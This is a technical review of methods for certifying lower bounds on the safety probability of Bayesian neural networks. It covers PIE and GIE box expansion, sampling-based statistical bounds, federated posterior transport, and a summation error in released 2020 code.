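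The proposition also does not guarantee that PIE gives a better bound when both methods make the same number of calls. PIE makes one call for each draw whose first box fails, but at least two for every other draw, since it stops only when a box fails. The static-box method always makes one call per draw. Suppose each method may make two calls on the two-weight network with λ = 1, and the first two draws are (0, 0) and (−1, 0.5). PIE uses both calls on the first draw and reports 0.466. The static-box method tests one box around each draw and reports the better bound of 0.582, as in the worked run of the previous section. For this reason, Batten and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of calls in their experiments, where the proposition no longer guarantees which method will do better.

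The "state of the art" in the abstract refers to a single rival method. As related work, Batten and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues that uses mathematical duality. It would give P_safe exactly with the best choice of its multipliers, though finding them may be impractical. Proposition 3.1 does not compare PIE or GIE with that method.

The proposition also leaves open whether PIE or GIE gives the tighter bound. Batten and colleagues explain that GIE might fall below PIE because, if ρ is too large, GIE's box can extend into unsafe weights. The same problem can also put GIE below the static-box method, which contradicts the second half of their proposition.

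### A counterexample for GIE

The paper gives no separate proof for GIE and calls the argument "similar". But the proof for PIE depends on PIE testing the static box, which GIE does not do, because its first box is larger for any positive ρ. If that larger box passes, it covers the static box, so this case causes no problem. If it fails, GIE discards the draw, although the static box might have passed.

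The author's own analysis of the two-weight network gives a counterexample. Suppose the draw is (−0.05, −0.05) and λ = 1. The static box then runs from −1.05 to 0.95 in both weights. Its largest output is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the box passes, and its mass is 0.682 × 0.682 = 0.465.

Both weights are negative at this draw, so the ReLUs return 0 and the gradient is zero in both coordinates. GIE therefore extends its box further in every direction. With ρ = 0.1, its first box extends to (1.05, 1.05), where the output is 1.1025. This weight vector is unsafe, so every sound verifier must reject the box. In a run with this one draw, the static-box method certifies 0.465 and GIE certifies 0. The same happens for any ρ above 0.05, since the upper corner then lies beyond (1, 1).

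For λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, about 5% of draws from this network's posterior give a static box that passes and a first GIE box that fails, according to numerical integration.

The problem also occurs with nonzero gradients, so it is not due only to GIE's rule of expanding even when a zero gradient gives no guidance. If the outer ReLU is removed, the output is w₂ · ReLU(w₁). For the draw (0.5, −0.4), again with λ = 1, the static box runs from −0.5 to 1.5 in w₁ and from −1.4 to 0.6 in w₂. The largest output over this box is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the box passes, with a mass of about 0.403.

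At the draw, w₂ is negative, so raising w₁ lowers the output and looks safe. GIE therefore extends the box further up in w₁, to 1.7 when ρ = 0.2. However, the box also contains positive values of w₂, up to 0.6, where raising w₁ raises the output. The largest output is now 1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02, and the box fails. The gradient is accurate at the draw, but the box is wide enough to contain points where the gradient has the opposite sign.

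To repair this, GIE can test the static box first for each draw and keep it if the GIE boxes fail. Every box that the static-box method verifies then lies inside GIE's verified set, and the proof for PIE applies word for word. This adds at most one verifier call per draw. Testing the static box only after the first GIE box fails avoids the extra call on draws where that first box succeeds.

Both counterexamples refute the claim that GIE's bound is never lower than the static one. They do not cast doubt on the validity of any GIE bound, because GIE keeps only boxes that the verifier has accepted. They concern GIE as Batten and colleagues describe it in print. Batten and colleagues have also released code, and an implementation that tests a smaller box first would not have the problem.

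The practical effect is probably small when the starting width is small. A narrow first box fails only for draws close to unsafe weights or to weights that the verifier cannot handle, and in a network with thousands of weights, the narrow static box that GIE misses has almost no probability mass. In the experiments of Batten and colleagues, GIE's average bound was never below that of the static-box method, but this is evidence only about the networks they tested, and a proposition would have to hold for all networks.

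### Why width matters so much in large networks

Enlarging a box should produce large gains because the box's mass is a product with one factor for each weight. In a large network, a small change in width therefore has an enormous effect on the mass.

With 1,000 weights, a box centred on the posterior mean and extending 1.5 standard deviations each way has a mass of around 10⁻⁶², which is useless as a lower bound. Doubling the box's width raises the mass to 0.067, and widening it by another 30%, to 3.9 standard deviations each way, raises the mass to about 0.9.

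For the intervals of *k* weights to contain a mass of 0.9 together, each weight may fall outside its interval with a probability of at most about 0.105/*k*, where 0.105 is −ln 0.9. The tails of a normal distribution thin so quickly that making this probability much smaller requires only a slightly wider interval.

| Number of weights | Mass of centred box at 3 standard deviations | Half-width for a mass of 0.9, in standard deviations |
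|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹² | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ | 5.3 |

This arithmetic shows that static boxes of three standard deviations cannot work in large networks, but Batten and colleagues use it to argue that no static box can. A user can set the width to 5.3 standard deviations instead, and for a million weights a single static box at the posterior mean would then be enough, if it passed. The method's weakness is that it must use one width for every specification and every draw. A width that passes for one photograph may fail for the next, and a narrower width that passes for both may give boxes with almost no mass. PIE searches for a suitable width each time.

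Both methods, however, centre their boxes on random draws rather than on the posterior mean. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times that of the weight, so a box around a typical draw must be about √2 times as wide to have the same mass. By the author's estimate, a mass of 0.9 then requires a half-width of around 5.5 standard deviations for 1,000 weights and 7.5 for a million. A method may choose its candidate boxes in any way, so it could try one centred on the posterior mean first.

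The same arithmetic gives the gain that GIE can contribute. Suppose the verifier accepts a centred box only up to three standard deviations in each weight's unsafe direction, but sets no limit in the other direction. With 1,000 weights, extending the box indefinitely in that other direction raises its mass from 0.067 to 0.259, because each weight can then leave its interval on only one side. A modest extension gives most of this gain, since with ρ = 0.3 the longer side reaches 3.9 standard deviations and the mass is 0.247.

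These figures all assume that the box passes verification, and expanding a box does not make it easier to verify. PIE finds roughly the widest box around a given draw that a given verifier accepts. If LBP rejects every box wider than three standard deviations either side of the mean in a network with 1,000 weights, a PIE box centred on the mean cannot have a mass above 0.067, however small the expansion steps. The true safe set may extend much further, but LBP's errors grow as the box widens. Widening the intervals of a weight and a node value by 30%, as the step from 3 to 3.9 standard deviations might do, increases the largest possible error in their product by about 70%. In a large network, the main obstacle to a high bound is proving that a wide enough box is safe.

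## What random sampling shows about a certified bound

A certified bound may be far below P_safe, and you can't tell how far from the bound alone. Random sampling gives an independent estimate of P_safe. One can draw weight vectors from the posterior, check each resulting network against the specification and compute the fraction found safe. Subtracting the certified bound from this fraction estimates the gap.

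Each draw is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up safe with probability P_safe, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of weights. The harder part is checking whether each drawn network is safe.

### The check decides what the fraction estimates

The exact check takes one run of the network if *T* contains a single input, but it is the NP-complete problem from the first section if *T* contains every small change to a photograph. Researchers often replace it with an incomplete verifier, which can fail to confirm that a safe *T* is safe, or an attack, which can miss unsafe inputs in *T*.

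An incomplete verifier, such as bound propagation with the weights fixed, accepts only safe networks but also rejects some safe ones. The fraction it accepts therefore estimates the probability that a drawn network passes the verifier, which is smaller than P_safe. The bias can be severe. In the four-weight network used earlier to compare IBP with LBP, IBP would certify 0% of draws from the safe box, while LBP would certify 100%.

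An attack searches *T* for a failing input, usually by following the network's gradient. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and moves back into *T* whenever a step leaves it. Anyone can confirm a failure that an attack finds by running the network on that input. But an attack can miss failing inputs, so the fraction of networks that survive it tends to overestimate the safety probability.

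Together, the two checks bracket the truth:

P(network passes the verifier) ≤ P_safe ≤ P(network survives the attack)

Suppose a team draws 500 networks. The verifier accepts 430, the attack breaks 20, and the other 50 are undecided, so the safe fraction of the sample is between 0.86 and 0.96. After allowing for sampling error at each end, by the method described next, the team can say with at least 90% confidence that P_safe is between about 0.83 and 0.97. Drawing more networks would reduce the sampling error, but only a better verifier or a better attack can reduce the 0.10 gap left by the undecided networks.

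### How much a finite sample supports

The standard way to turn such a count into a statistical lower bound is the exact binomial method, named after Clopper and Pearson. If *k* of *n* drawn networks are safe, the bound at 95% confidence is the value *p* that solves

Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of seeing at least *k* safe networks if the safety probability were *p*. For any lower *p*, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The method assumes that the draws are independent and that their number is fixed in advance, so a team that keeps sampling until the result looks good can't use it.

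When every network in the sample is safe, the equation reduces to pⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Draws | No unsafe network, 95% confidence | One unsafe network, 95% confidence | No unsafe network, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 500 | 0.9940 | 0.9905 | 0.9908 |
| 3,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9984 | 0.9985 |
| 30,000 | 0.99990 | 0.99984 | 0.99985 |

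Even if all 50 sampled networks are safe, the safety probability could be 0.942. Supporting 0.9999 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws without a failure, because the number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability being ruled out. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many draws.

These bounds apply to P_safe only if the check never accepts an unsafe network. If the check is an attack and all 500 sampled networks survive it, the bound of 0.994 applies to the probability of surviving that attack, and P_safe could be lower.

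### Two comparisons with certified bounds

Wicker and colleagues (2020) compared their certified bounds with sampled estimates for networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They drew 500 weight vectors from each posterior and averaged the results over 100 test images. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 nodes, they report a certified bound within 5% of the estimate.

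That would be an impressively small gap for a network with more than half a million weights, but both sides of the comparison are in doubt. Wicker and colleagues don't specify how they checked each sampled network, so we can't tell whether any bias makes the sampling estimate too high or too low. The published code for the certified side contains the error mentioned earlier, which inflates the bounds. The average also doesn't show how the gap varies between images. A mean gap of 0.05 over 100 images could come from a gap of 0.05 on every image, or from a gap of 1 on five images and none on the rest.

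Batten and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected code and with their own methods, PIE and GIE. They drew 50 weight vectors for each estimate and checked them with IBP. For most of their networks, a gap remained between the estimate and the certified bound, even with PIE and GIE.

IBP's only possible error is to reject a safe network, so apart from sampling error, the true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones. Even a bound that matched its estimate might have a gap, because IBP may have rejected some safe networks. With 50 draws, the sampling error isn't negligible. If 40 of 50 networks pass for a single image, the one-sided 95% limits on the probability of passing are about 0.68 and 0.89. Averaging over many images reduces this error, but by less if all the images share the same 50 draws.

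### Fixing the error in advance

A team can also decide on the precision first and let it determine the number of draws. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, take this approach. They estimate the probability *p* that a drawn network has a failing input in *T*, which is 1 − P_safe for the matching specification. Their estimate p̂ has to satisfy

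P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ γ

where θ is the largest acceptable error and γ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. A Chernoff bound, which holds whatever the value of *p*, gives a sufficient number of draws:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ and γ both at 0.075, as in all their experiments, this comes to 292 draws.

Fewer draws, and so fewer verification problems, are enough when *p* is close to 0 or 1, because the results then vary less. A sharper bound by Pascal Massart uses this fact but requires the unknown *p*. Cardelli and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for *p* after each draw, put its least favourable end into Massart's bound, and stop once they have as many draws as the smaller of the two bounds requires. They need at most 181 draws if the interval lies entirely above 0.9, and at most 171 if it lies entirely below 0.1.

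An error of 0.075 is still large for a safety claim. If all 292 networks are safe, the guarantee supports a P_safe of at least 0.925. If the number of draws was fixed beforehand, the exact binomial bound for the same result is 0.990, at a higher confidence of 95%. Cutting θ to 0.01 would raise the number of draws the Chernoff bound requires to more than 16,000.

The guarantee also covers only the sampling error, so its meaning depends on how each drawn network is checked. For small networks that tell ones from sevens, Cardelli and colleagues used a reachability method, which finds the extreme outputs over *T*. That method scales poorly, so they let only one small feature of each image vary. For all ten digits, and for a traffic-sign network with over four million weights, they used gradient attacks tailored to each drawn network. The digit experiments took an average of 120 seconds per image.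 The attack results estimate the probability that an attack succeeds. The true probability that a failing input exists may be higher, because an attack can miss one.

In these experiments, the estimated safety probability also depended on the posterior, even though networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and dropout (which switches off random nodes) had similar accuracy on the ones and sevens. As the specification became stricter, the dropout networks went abruptly from almost all safe to almost all unsafe, while the others changed gradually. Sampling works with all three posteriors because it only requires drawing networks from them, but any error in the approximate posterior carries over to the estimate.

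### Sampling the inputs

For a network with fixed weights and random inputs, each sampled input takes one run to check, and the fraction that are safe is an unbiased estimate of the safety probability. Wang and Tsiotras contrast sampling-based verifiers, which work on any network but need more samples for higher confidence, with analytical verifiers, which give a definite answer. Plain sampling needs about three billion runs to show that the failure probability is below one in a billion. A 2018 method by Webb and colleagues instead uses multi-level splitting, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones and estimates each separately.

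Analytical methods sometimes rely on sampling too. The method of Wang and Tsiotras must compute the probability that the input satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which is easy for Gaussian inputs. For other distributions, they suggest numerical integration or random sampling, but random sampling makes the final bound statistical.

Sampling inputs is a poor substitute for checking all of *T*. Cardelli and colleagues note that adversarial inputs often occupy a negligibly small part of the input space. If one input in a billion fails, a million random inputs will almost certainly include no failures, while a gradient-based attack may find one in a few steps.

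### Sampling inside the verifier

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use random inputs to tighten bound propagation. Their method, PT-LiRPA, applies to networks with fixed weights. LBP's lines around a ReLU get looser as the node's input range widens, and guaranteed ranges are often much too wide in deep layers. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs from *T* and uses the lowest and highest values seen at each node.

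In an example with two inputs and two hidden layers, the true minimum output is −33. IBP gives a lower bound of −56, and CROWN, a widely used form of LBP, gives −42. When CROWN uses ranges estimated from 10,000 random inputs, its bound rises to −34.4. In larger experiments, Marzari and colleagues report that PT-LiRPA certifies, with at least 99% confidence, input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case methods.

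Sampling makes the bound's soundness probabilistic. A sampled range can never be wider than the true one and is usually narrower. If an input pushes a node outside its sampled range, the node's output may fall outside the lines meant to bound it, so the final bound can be false. Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees against this.

One builds on a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks. With enough samples, the output bound holds for at least a fraction *R* of the inputs in *T*, with a confidence of ψ. For a single node, their formula is

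n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R

which gives 59 samples when ψ and *R* are both 0.95. This is the classical figure for a range with one estimated end. When both ends come from the same sample, as they do here, the classical figure is 93, so the formula needs a small correction. The larger problem is that the guarantee allows failures on the remaining 1 − *R* of the inputs, and an attacker would look for exactly those. Marzari and colleagues themselves call it weak.

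Their other guarantee covers every input in *T*. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum might lie below the lowest value seen. It then widens each range by that estimate. In the small example, this lowers the bound slightly, to −34.9. But the theory describes the limit of very many samples and assumes that the extreme values follow a particular kind of distribution. Marzari and colleagues also say they can't compute in advance how many samples a given precision will take.

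The guarantee gets harder to use as networks grow. If each node's range has a probability of 2*p* of being wrong, the chance that at least one of *m* ranges is wrong can be as high as 2*mp*. An overall confidence of 99% for 1,000 nodes therefore requires a *p* of 0.000005, and the amount by which each range is widened grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*.

Two inputs are also an unusually easy case. A node that adds up 784 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has a minimum of −784. The lowest value among 10,000 random inputs will typically be around −62 (author's calculation), because the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel. Interval arithmetic would find the node's exact range immediately. Random sampling is a poor way to find a minimum in many dimensions, even though it estimates probabilities well in any number of dimensions.

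If a Bayesian method tested its boxes with sampled ranges, its result would be a statistical lower bound rather than a certified one, and the chances of error would add up over all the boxes tested. The dominance proof for PIE would also need to be revised, since it assumes that testing the same box always gives the same answer.

### What a certificate adds

Sampling is the better tool for many purposes. In a static-box run with 1,000 weights and a half-width of three standard deviations, the boxes have so little mass that the certified bound is practically zero even if 450 of 500 pass. But a box passes only if the weight vector at its centre is safe, so 450 passes would mean that at least 450 of the 500 randomly drawn networks are safe. This would give a statistical lower bound of about 0.87 at 95% confidence, with no extra verifier calls.

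When IBP accepts a box, it also accepts every weight vector inside it. The certified bound from any set of IBP boxes is therefore no higher than the probability that a random weight vector passes IBP on its own, which is no higher than P_safe. With enough draws, sampling weight vectors and checking each with IBP will get at least as close to P_safe as any set of IBP boxes can.

Wicker and colleagues object that statistical methods can't in practice give certified guarantees, which they consider important for safety-critical applications. They are right that sampling leaves some chance that the bound is wrong, but that chance can be made very small with little computation. A requirement that P_safe be at least 0.95 already allows one unsafe network in twenty, and it would be odd to accept that while refusing a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong. A more serious worry is that the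 check on a sampled network may miss the worst input, which can happen when the check is an attack but not when it is a sound verifier.

Certificates have a clearer advantage when the required probability is very high. For 1,000 weights, a box that extends 3.9 standard deviations each way from the mean has a mass of 0.9, and extending it to only about 7.1 raises the mass to 1 − 10⁻⁹. If the verifier accepts the wider box, one call proves a bound that sampling would need about three billion draws to support. A certificate also identifies a whole region of safe weights, whereas sampling identifies only the individual vectors that passed.

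### When the certified bound is higher than the estimate

A certified bound should not exceed P_safe, so a sampled estimate below the bound looks like a contradiction. Often it isn't one.

A certified bound and the number it is compared with may refer to different specifications. Batten and colleagues list a certified average of 74% for one MNIST network next to an accuracy under attack of 16%. These figures don't conflict, because the certified figure is for changes of 0.001 per pixel, while the attack could change each pixel by 0.05.

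Sampling error is another ordinary reason for an estimate to fall below the certified bound. If the bound is 0.95 and 46 of 50 sampled networks are safe, the estimate is 0.92. Even if P_safe is exactly 0.95, an estimate of 0.92 or lower occurs about 24% of the time.

The check applied to each sample may also be weaker than the verifier used to compute the certificate, as IBP is weaker than LBP in the four-weight network. Batten and colleagues used LBP to certify the boxes and IBP to check the samples, so their estimates could fall below a correct bound however many networks they sampled.

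Each failure found by an attack comes with an input that anyone can test. If the certified bound is 0.95, on average at most 25 of 500 networks sampled from the posterior should be unsafe. If an attack breaks 100 of them, using the same specification and posterior as the bound, then the bound is wrong beyond reasonable doubt. The mistake may be in the code rather than the method.

Two further tests can locate the mistake. The first tests the verifier by attacking weight vectors drawn from inside the certified boxes, and a single successful attack disproves the certificate. The second tests the computed mass by counting how many fresh posterior draws land in the boxes, which doesn't require running the network. If a program reports a mass of 0.7 and none of 50 fresh draws lies in any box, the reported mass is wrong.

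Both tests are worth running even when the bound is below the estimate, because a faulty program can report a bound that is correct but unproved. For example, if a network's P_safe is 0.95 and the program reports 0.7, sampling will not expose the fault.

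## What to check before comparing two reported bounds

The difference between two certified lower bounds equals the difference between their gaps only if both are valid and bound the same safety probability. The name a paper gives the problem is not a reliable way to tell which probability it bounds. Batten and colleagues note that other papers call the problem of finding P_safe "probabilistic safety" or "adversarial robustness", and "adversarial robustness" often means something else. A bound may also be invalid even when the paper's formulas are correct, because the program that produced the reported numbers may compute something different.

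### Safe on one input, on every input, or on average

The pointwise safety probability of an input is the chance that a drawn network is safe on that input alone. P_safe never exceeds the lowest pointwise probability in *T*, so a lower bound of 0.80 on P_safe is also a lower bound on the pointwise probability of every input in *T*. A lower bound on the pointwise probabilities is not necessarily a lower bound on P_safe. In the earlier example of ten networks, every pointwise probability is 0.9 and P_safe is 0. If one method reports a bound of 0.85 on the pointwise probability and another reports 0.80 on P_safe, the first bound isn't tighter, because it gives no information about P_safe.

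Pointwise results give a bound on P_safe when *T* is finite and failures are rare. If *T* contains *m* inputs and each fails with probability at most δ, the union bound gives P_safe ≥ 1 − *m*δ, which is 0.99 for ten inputs and a δ of 0.001. This bound doesn't help when *T* contains every small change to a photograph, because *m* is then infinite.

In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues also relate P_safe to the network's average output. If a safe output is one whose *i*-th coordinate exceeds a positive number *a*, they state that

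*a* · P_safe(*T*, *S*) ≤ the lowest value over *x* in *T* of E[ f_i^w(*x*) ]

where E is the average over the posterior. The inequality also needs the output never to be negative. If half the posterior gives an output of 2 and the other half gives −10, then with *a* = 1 the left side is 0.5 and the right side is −4. Class probabilities are never negative, so for them the inequality holds. If P_safe is at least 0.9 for the specification "the right class has a probability above 0.6", the averaged probability of that class is at least 0.54 throughout *T*. That is more than half, so the averaged prediction is right on every allowed input.

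The usual specification only requires the right class to score highest, which is too weak for this argument. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the networks give the right one a probability of 0.51 while the other 10% give it 0. Then P_safe is 0.9, but the right class's average probability is 0.459, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

Decision robustness, as Wicker and colleagues define it in 2023, is a yes-or-no property: the averaged decision must be safe for every input in *T*. To establish it for a classifier, they bound the averaged class probabilities. They take disjoint boxes J_1, J_2 and so on, and use bound propagation to find a number m_i that the right class's probability never falls below for any weights in J_i and any input in *T*. Then

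averaged probability of the right class ≥ Σ_i P(J_i) · m_i

The part of the posterior outside the boxes adds nothing to the lower bound, since a probability can be as low as 0. The decision is robust if this lower bound is higher than the upper bound for every other class.

Boxes that fail the P_safe test still count toward a bound on the averaged probability. Suppose there are two classes and two boxes with a mass of 0.4 each, and the right class's probability is at least 0.9 in one box and at least 0.45 in the other. The averaged probability is then at least 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, which is above 0.5 and so proves the decision robust. Only the box with the minimum of 0.9 passes the P_safe test, so the certified bound on P_safe is 0.40. Both bounds come from the same boxes and verifier, but it would make no sense to call 0.54 the tighter one, because they bound different quantities.

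The formula is harder to use for regression, where outputs have no lower limit. A finite set of bounded boxes never covers a whole normal posterior, and the uncovered part could contribute an arbitrarily low output. Wicker and colleagues say the regression bound follows in a similar way, but the formula gives no finite bound without a further argument about the uncovered part.

### What BNN-DP and the functional Lagrangian method bound

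BNN-DP, a 2023 method by Adams and colleagues, uses dynamic programming. In a later version of their own 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues say BNN-DP gives more precise results than methods that work on boxes of weights, because it propagates bounds through the values inside the network. They add that it covers only decision robustness. A BNN-DP result therefore can't show that PIE's bound on P_safe is loose.

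Published descriptions differ on what the 2021 method of Berrada and colleagues bounds. The method replaces the multipliers of classical Lagrangian duality with functions. Batten and colleagues say it gives lower bounds on probabilistic robustness, their name for P_safe. Wicker and colleagues said in 2023 that it certifies a special case of decision robustness, but the later version of their paper lists it under both headings. Anyone comparing its figures with a bound on P_safe should check whether the specification tests each sampled network or only their average.

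Both versions of the paper by Wicker and colleagues also say that the method of Berrada and colleagues requires weights with a bounded range. A normal posterior must be cut off before such a method can handle it, and this changes the quantity. Suppose the cut-off discards every weight vector outside a box of mass *M* and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A draw from the original posterior falls in the box with probability *M*, so

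P_safe(original) ≥ *M* · P_safe(truncated)

The loss can be large. With 1,000 weights and a cut-off at three standard deviations, *M* is 0.067. If a verifier proves the whole box safe, P_safe is 1 for the truncated posterior, but the same proof gives a lower bound of only 0.067 for the original. With a cut-off at five standard deviations, *M* is 0.9994 and the difference hardly matters.

### Different models from the same posteriors

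In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train on their own data and send only their models to a central server. Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, study the case where each client sends a posterior once and the server combines the posteriors. The combination rule determines which model people use, and therefore which safety probability matters.

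One rule for combining clients' posteriors, federated averaging (FedAvg), draws a weight vector from each posterior and averages the draws. The product of Gaussians instead multiplies the posterior densities and rescales the result. Suppose a network has a single weight and there are two clients, one with a normal posterior of mean 0 and variance 1, the other with mean 4 and variance 0.25. If both clients count equally, FedAvg gives a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.3125. The product gives one with mean 3.2 and variance 0.2, closer to the more confident client. If the network is safe when the weight is at most 3, P_safe is 0.963 under FedAvg and 0.327 under the product (author's calculation). A certified lower bound of 0.90 would therefore be correct for the FedAvg model but false for the product model.

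Certificates for the clients' own models don't apply to the averaged model either. In the two-weight network used throughout, the output is ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)) and is safe up to 1. The weights (4, 0.1) and (0.1, 4) both give an output of 0.4, but their average, (2.05, 2.05), gives about 4.2. Two clients with narrow posteriors, one around each of the first two points, could therefore each have a P_safe near 1 while the averaged model has a P_safe near 0.

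Mohammadi and colleagues verify the boxes after averaging. Each client supplies disjoint boxes and their probability masses. The server picks one box from each client and averages the endpoints. The resulting box contains exactly the weights that averaging can produce from those boxes. If it passes the verifier, the server adds the product of the clients' masses to the bound. Multiplying the masses is valid when the clients' draws are independent.

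A transported certificate can fairly be compared with a direct one, which is found by searching for safe boxes under the averaged distribution itself, because both bound the same P_safe. On handwritten digits and images of clothing, with two, three or five clients, the average transported bounds ranged from 22.51% to 46.89%, and the direct FedAvg bounds from 72.58% to 91.20%. Part of this gap comes from multiplying the clients' coverages. If each client's boxes cover 0.8 of its posterior, the products can't add up to more than 0.64 with two clients or 0.33 with five.

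The same experiments provide less evidence about the product rule. Mohammadi and colleagues gave every client's weights the same standard deviation, 0.00001, and used equal shares for FedAvg. Under those settings, their formulas give the product rule and FedAvg the same mean and variance, so the two distributions are identical. The researchers conclude that different global posteriors can behave differently under certification, but any difference between these two sets of results must come from something other than the rule, such as separate random draws or training runs.

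### Specifications and averages

Two papers can both bound P_safe for the same network but use different specifications. They may differ in the size of the allowed input changes or in the set of safe outputs. Batten and colleagues define the safe set by one inequality, which for a classifier compares the right class with one chosen rival, whereas Wicker and colleagues allow several inequalities at once. In digit recognition, beating one rival is easier than beating all nine. Nine separate bounds of 0.99, one for each rival, prove only a bound of 0.91 for beating all nine.

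Many published figures are averages over test images, so they depend on which images were chosen. Mohammadi and colleagues average over 50 images that the network classifies correctly. In one group of their clothing models, the mean accuracy was about 52%, but the mean direct bound was above 80%. An average over all test images would have been far lower, because few sampled networks are likely to be right on an image that the mean network gets wrong.

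It can also be unclear whether a reported number is a certified bound. The code of Mohammadi and colleagues stores a quantity named "empirical_safety", the fraction of sampled weight vectors that IBP accepts. It was 5.47 to 13.25 percentage points higher than the direct certificates, but it isn't a certified lower bound, so the higher value doesn't make it a better certificate. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that it isn't the exact safety probability or a formal upper bound either.

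### The error in the 2020 code

To add up the masses of disjoint boxes, a program should multiply within each box and then sum over the boxes. Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper does these operations in the opposite order. Let p_ij be the probability that weight *j* falls in box *i*'s interval. The two calculations are

correct: Σ_i ∏_j p_ij

2020 code: ∏_j Σ_i p_ij

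The code first merges overlapping intervals for the same weight, so it doesn't count probability twice within one weight. The multiplication then causes a problem, because the expanded product includes every combination of intervals, even those that take one weight's interval from one box and the next weight's from another. The verifier never tested these mixed boxes.

Under a standard normal posterior over *k* weights, each weight has a probability of 0.341 of falling between −1 and 0, and the same probability of falling between 0 and 1. Two boxes, one with every weight in the first interval and the other with every weight in the second, therefore have a total probability of 2 × 0.341^*k*. The code computes 0.683^*k*, which is larger by a factor of 2^(*k*−1).

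| Number of weights | Correct mass | Mass by the code's rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.466 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.000043 | 0.022 | 512 |

An inflated total may still lie below P_safe, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, with no ReLU, and its output for the input 1 must not be negative. The network is safe exactly when the weights have the same sign, so P_safe is 0.5. A verifier would correctly accept the box with both weights between 0 and 5 and the box with both between −5 and 0, which have a total mass of just under 0.5. The code's rule gives almost 1, so it would certify the network as nearly always safe even though it fails half the time.

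The error is larger in large networks, where the correct masses are tiny, and users can see a strong certificate when the method has proved practically nothing. With 1,000 weights, ten static boxes that each extend three standard deviations from a random draw have a total mass of around 10⁻¹⁵. The code's rule instead gives about 0.94 (author's calculation), because the ten intervals for any single weight together cover nearly all of that weight's posterior.

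Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to check this part of the code without telling them it might be wrong, and both found the same mistake. The formula printed in the 2020 paper is correct, but Batten and colleagues say the published values are large overestimates. The aircraft bounds of 0.9739 and 0.9798 quoted earlier come from that paper, so they should not count as certified until someone recomputes them.

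The code excerpt also suggests that the box width depends on each weight's standard deviation, because the program multiplies the margin by an array named "std" when it computes the masses. The paper's algorithm uses the variance instead.

### Whether the later results are affected

The later version of the 2023 paper cites Batten and colleagues, but its main text doesn't mention the error. Wicker and colleagues say there that the cited method is based on mixed integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique. But Batten and colleagues use bound propagation, and they explain that mixed integer programming can't be applied directly to Bayesian networks.

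The analysis by Batten and colleagues concerns the 2020 code. The 2023 paper has a separate code release, so the finding doesn't settle whether the later figures are sound. A simple limit helps to judge them. Since a static box has the most mass when it is centred on the posterior mean, *N* of them can't certify more than *N* times the mass of one centred box:

certified bound ≤ *N* · (p_λ)^*k*

Here *k* is the number of weights and p_λ is the probability that a normally distributed weight falls within λ standard deviations of its mean.

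One result in the 2023 paper fails this test. Wicker and colleagues divided the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reported a P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of them. They report using five draws and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, on networks with 125 hidden nodes and about 5,000 parameters. Even with only 1,000 weights, one centred box of that width has a probability mass of about 0.000004, so the bound from five boxes can't exceed 0.00002. With 5,000 weights, the limit is around 10⁻²⁷.

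The reported results therefore don't fit the paper's stated settings and formula. The 2020 error alone wouldn't explain the mismatch, because its rule would give only about 0.15 for five such draws with 1,000 weights, and less with more weights (author's estimate). Perhaps the experiments used wider boxes than the paper states, or the program computes the masses differently. Until someone inspects the code or repeats the runs, these figures are weak evidence of how tight the method's bounds are.

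The later version contains at least one result that this error can't have inflated. Wicker and colleagues report a lower bound of about 0.8 on P_safe for a collision-avoidance network trained to be robust, using a single draw with a suitable margin. A single draw gives only one box, so both orders of operations give the same answer.

### Rounding

The proof by Mohammadi and colleagues, like others of its kind, relies on the verifier being sound. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a program can be unsound even when its algorithm is sound on paper.

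Single-precision numbers, the usual format for neural networks, carry about seven significant digits. A node that adds 784 terms of size around 1 can have a rounding error of up to about 0.04, though the typical error is far smaller. If a verifier accepts a box because the right class leads by a computed margin of 0.00001, it hasn't proved that the true margin is positive. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Even then, the proof concerns exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its own results, possibly in a different order on different hardware. A specification can allow for this by requiring a clear margin between the classes.

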